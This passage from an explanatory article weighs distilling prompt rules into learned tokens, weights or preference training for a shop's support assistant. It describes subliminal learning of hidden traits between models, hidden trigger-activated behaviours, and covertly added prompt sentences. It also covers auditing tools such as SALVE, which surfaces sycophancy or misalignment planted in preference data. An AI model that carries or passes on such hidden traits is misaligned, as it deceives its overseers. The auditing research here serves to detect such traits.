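Cloud and colleagues prove that this follows from how neural networks learn. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights and training has moved the teacher by a small step Δ_T. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the distillation data change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its step Δ_S is proportional to JᵀJΔ_T, so

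Δ_S · Δ_T ∝ ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher in weight space, whatever the data are about. It also gets better at whatever the teacher's step was meant to improve, except in the rare case where the product is exactly zero. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that traits such as a favorite animal are simplistic and that the mechanism needs further study.

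### What this means for a distilled prompt

Hu and colleagues point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a form of context distillation in which the queries are unrelated to the prompt. Teacher and student are usually the same model, so they meet the condition of sharing a base model. If they differ only in the prompt, the teacher has no other traits that the student lacks, which limits the risk of transferring unintended ones. The shop's student might apply a rule to subjects that the training queries didn't cover, which may or may not be desirable.

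The risk arises when the teacher differs in some other way. A developer might fine-tune the model on comparisons made by staff, then use the fine-tuned version to teach the original, passing on habits that appear in no prompt. Or a supplier might add a sentence to the teacher's prompt and leave that sentence out of the file. Using a teacher from another model family reduces the risk but may not remove it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that traits can pass between different models when the queries cover many subjects.

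Most of these experiments train weights. The effect on learned tokens is less clear, but Hu and colleagues give reason for concern. They kept a model's weights fixed and trained soft prompts of 128 vectors on number sequences from a teacher model that favored a certain animal. When they put the soft prompt in the system prompt's position and asked the model to repeat its system prompt, it often named the animal. In a separate experiment, training only the model's embedding matrix produced a stronger effect than the usual adapters on the inner layers, and it worked even on Llama models where the adapters had little effect. This makes it unlikely that adapters are the whole explanation, contrary to what the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) suggests.

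None of these experiments tested a single learned token, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that one vector might be enough to pass on a trait. It reports that a single direction in the teacher's activations accounts for most of the effect. Removing this direction while the prompted teacher wrote the data left students almost unaffected, and adding it to an unprompted teacher passed on the trait. But a direction in the model's activations is not the same as an input vector, so these results don't establish whether a single token is safe or at risk.

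### Recovering the prompt from the replies

The same research offers auditors a new check. Let s* be the prompt that produced the training replies. Hu and colleagues show that the average loss on those replies under any prompt s is a constant plus the average of

D( p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s) )

This divergence is zero when s is the true prompt, so in theory no other prompt fits the replies as well.

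Their method, SALVE, uses this to search for the prompt. It

1. trains a soft prompt to predict the replies,
2. has the model put the soft prompt into words, one sentence at a time,
3. scores each candidate text by its loss on 256 training examples, and
4. extends the four best candidates by another sentence.

The next table gives averages over 20 runs for each search method, on number sequences from teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The last column shows how often the model chose the teacher's animal when given each text as its system prompt.

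| System prompt | Loss on new replies | Runs that named the animal | Chose the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| Suggested by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Best gradient search over words | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

An auditor with the base model and the shop's training replies could compute the loss under the prompt on file, then run SALVE. If SALVE found a text with a lower loss, the prompt on file would probably be incomplete or wrong. But the proof assumes that the developer sampled the replies at ordinary settings and kept them all. If the developer discarded every reply over 120 words, a prompt that strictly requires brevity might fit better than the true one.

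Some trained behavior has no equivalent prompt. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), subliminal learning gave students abilities that instructions could not reproduce. A model counted letters correctly 27.3 percent of the time without a prompt and 29.8 percent with the best instructions, while the student reached 44.1 percent. On another task, the student approximated a complicated numerical function with an average error of 3.73. A prompt describing the task gave an error of 28.62, about five times the error from always guessing the average. An auditor who looks only for a matching prompt would miss such abilities. This matters most when the teacher is fine-tuned, because a prompted teacher's new behavior comes from its prompt by definition.

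### Direct comparisons

The most direct comparison of context distillation with preference training is old. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to be harmless, to be helpful and to write story outlines. They wrote two versions of each prompt, for example one asking for a harmless reply and one for a harmful reply, and had a model answer both. For context distillation, they fine-tuned LLaMA on the good replies alone. For their own method, they labeled the good reply in each pair as preferred, trained a preference model on the pairs, and used it for reinforcement learning.

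People then compared 200 pairs of answers per test on a scale where the two methods' scores add up to 9, and GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs. The sizes in the table are those of the model that wrote the training replies.

| Task | People, 7B | People, 30B | GPT-4 chose RLCD, 7B | GPT-4 chose RLCD, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.80 to 4.20 | 69.7% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | 5.73 to 3.27 | 5.72 to 3.28 | 89.5% | 74.9% |
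| Story outlines | 5.67 to 3.33 | 5.78 to 3.22 | 71.8% | 62.2% |

The preference method did clearly better on helpfulness and outlines, but people saw almost no difference in harmlessness with the smaller model. Its advantage probably comes from comparing good replies with bad ones. Distillation can only copy the good replies, including their faults, while preference training works as long as the good replies are better than the bad ones.

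Preference training worked less well when its labels were poor. Yang and colleagues also tested a standard method, in which a model writes two replies to the same prompt and then judges which is better. With the 7-billion-parameter model as judge, the resulting preference model matched human labels on harmlessness only 35.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. On harmlessness, GPT-4 chose RLCD over this method 84.8 percent of the time, a wider margin than RLCD had over context distillation. With the larger judge, GPT-4 rated the standard method about equal to RLCD on helpfulness and better on outlines.

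These results are of little help with the shop's choice today. The teacher was a model with no instruction training, steered by a short phrase in parentheses, and current models follow prompts far better. The evaluation also judged whole answers. In one example, the distilled model gave "The light bulb" as Thomas Edison's invention, while the RLCD model wrote a long paragraph. A shop with a 120-word limit might prefer the shorter answer.

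*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) examines how much of a chat model's behavior a prompt alone can produce. It compares the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, which Meta trained on examples and human preferences. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Helpfulness, disputed questions | Helpfulness, open questions | Depth, disputed questions | Depth, open questions |
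|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.21 | 3.08 | 1.49 | 2.36 |
| Base model with sample answers in the prompt | 4.00 | 4.34 | 3.18 | 3.46 |
| Chat model | 4.78 | 4.94 | 4.48 | 4.72 |

The prompt achieved about 70 percent of the chat model's gain in helpfulness and about half of its gain in depth. Lake and colleagues got closer by adding to the prompt a summary of the chat model's answer. On the open questions, the best of five answers from the base model then overlapped with the chat model's answer almost as much as two answers from the chat model overlap with each other (0.33 against 0.34). They conclude that alignment training brings out behavior the base model already has. But this method needs an aligned model to write a new summary for every question, which a fixed prompt, and therefore a learned token that copies it, can't include.

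Newer studies make slightly different comparisons. Si and colleagues' switchable safety modes performed as well as a two-stage method that used direct preference optimization, but the modes were learned from labeled replies, not from a compressed prompt. Korbak and colleagues compared control tokens only with supervised fine-tuning. A proper test for the shop would be to train a token and a preference-tuned model on the same queries, then score both on each of the five rules.

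### What preference fine-tuning does better

A shop's staff may recognize a good reply to a furious customer without being able to say what makes it good. They might reject one reply because it apologizes too much and another because it sounds like a form letter. Asking them to compare replies captures these judgments, and training on the comparisons can produce better replies than the prompted model wrote. A long prompt that tried to describe every case might work less well and still miss some.

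Preference training can also start from a pair of written prompts, as RLCD does. Yang and colleagues recommend that the two prompts differ in the intended quality and be otherwise as similar as possible, so that the model learns only that difference. The shop could ask for one reply that calms the customer and one that irritates them, then have staff check a sample of the pairs. An auditor could then read the prompts and the staff's corrections.

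Auditors also have tools for models whose training left no prompt. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its training changed it. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 fine-tuned variants, each with a hidden topic that came up only after a certain trigger. On 100 new variants, it identified the hidden topics much better than simple methods that only question the model. It also worked on new kinds of triggers, such as an invisible character. The training variants all had the smallest kind of low-rank change, but the adapter also worked on larger ones and on fully fine-tuned models. However, the hidden behaviors were artificial and similar to one another, so these results do not mean the adapter would detect that a support assistant had become too quick to offer refunds.

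Auditors can use SALVE to inspect preference data before anyone trains a model on it. Hu and colleagues ran it three times for each of five models on pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment. A language model read each recovered text and predicted how training would change the behavior. For almost every model, at least one of the three texts revealed the hidden trait, while randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic texts. Some recovered texts also contained nonsense, such as a remark about being judgmental about carbs. An auditor would have to run SALVE several times and test each suspicion on the trained model.

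Learned tokens can also help audit preference fine-tuning. The soft prompt in SALVE is a compressed, approximate version of what the data would teach a model. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Talaei and colleagues in which distilling a fine-tuned model into a trained key-value cache made the model easier to audit. A team that prefers to train on comparisons can still do audits, but it will depend more on new tools that sometimes miss things.

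### Choosing for each rule

The shop doesn't have to treat its whole prompt the same way. For each rule, the developer can go through these steps in order:

1. Test the rule without a prompt. If the model follows it as well as with the prompt, there is nothing to compress, and the developer only needs to keep the test.
2. Keep the rule as text if one failure would be expensive or if its wording changes often.
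3. If the prompted model follows the rule well enough, distill it. Use a learned token if some users need the rule switched off, and the weights if nobody does.
4. If the prompted model does not follow it well enough, rewrite the prompt. If that fails because nobody can describe the right behavior, train on preferences.

For the five rules, this might lead to the following choices.

| Rule | Choice | Reason | When to choose differently |
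|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the customer's language | Weights | Staff and customers both need it | Use a token if the shop can't run its own copy of the model |
| Stay under 120 words | Learned token | It affects every customer reply, but staff need longer answers | Keep it as text if the limit changes often |
| Never reveal internal prices | Text | It rarely applies, and a failure is expensive | Delete the prices if the assistant doesn't need them |
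| Refuse legal advice | Text | It rarely applies, and the exact wording matters | Add preference training if the model confuses legal advice with the return policy |
| Hand angry customers to a human | Preferences, with the rule also in text | Staff can recognize anger more easily than define it | Let separate software route these messages |

The product background and sample replies can still go into learned tokens. The rules that stay as text cost little. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2, 100 tokens of rules cost $800 per million requests, or about $20 if the server caches them. A small shop that uses a hosted model usually can't add learned tokens, so it should keep the whole prompt as cached text. Moving the language rule into the weights is worthwhile only if the model often breaks it without a prompt and the same model serves many assistants.

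A developer can also combine two methods for one rule. The word limit could use both a learned token and a sentence of text, since Radevski and colleagues found that the combination worked better than either alone on most models. Preference fine-tuning and text suit the rule about angry customers, because an auditor can read what the shop wants in the text and the model can learn judgment from the comparisons.

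The developer should train the token last, because a learned token works reliably only with the weights it was trained on. Before that, the developer should distill the language rule into the weights and then train on the staff's comparisons. If the comparisons came from outside the shop, the developer should inspect them before using them. When the token is trained, the teacher is the tuned model with the full prompt. The student is the same model with the token and the rules that stay as text, so the token learns to work with those rules. Using the same model for both also avoids passing on hidden traits from a different teacher.

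After each stage, the developer should save the weights and repeat the test of all five rules. If the finished assistant reveals an internal price, the developer can replace the token with the full prompt and send the same message again. If the failure stops, the token caused it. If it continues, the developer can load the weights from before the preference training and repeat the message.
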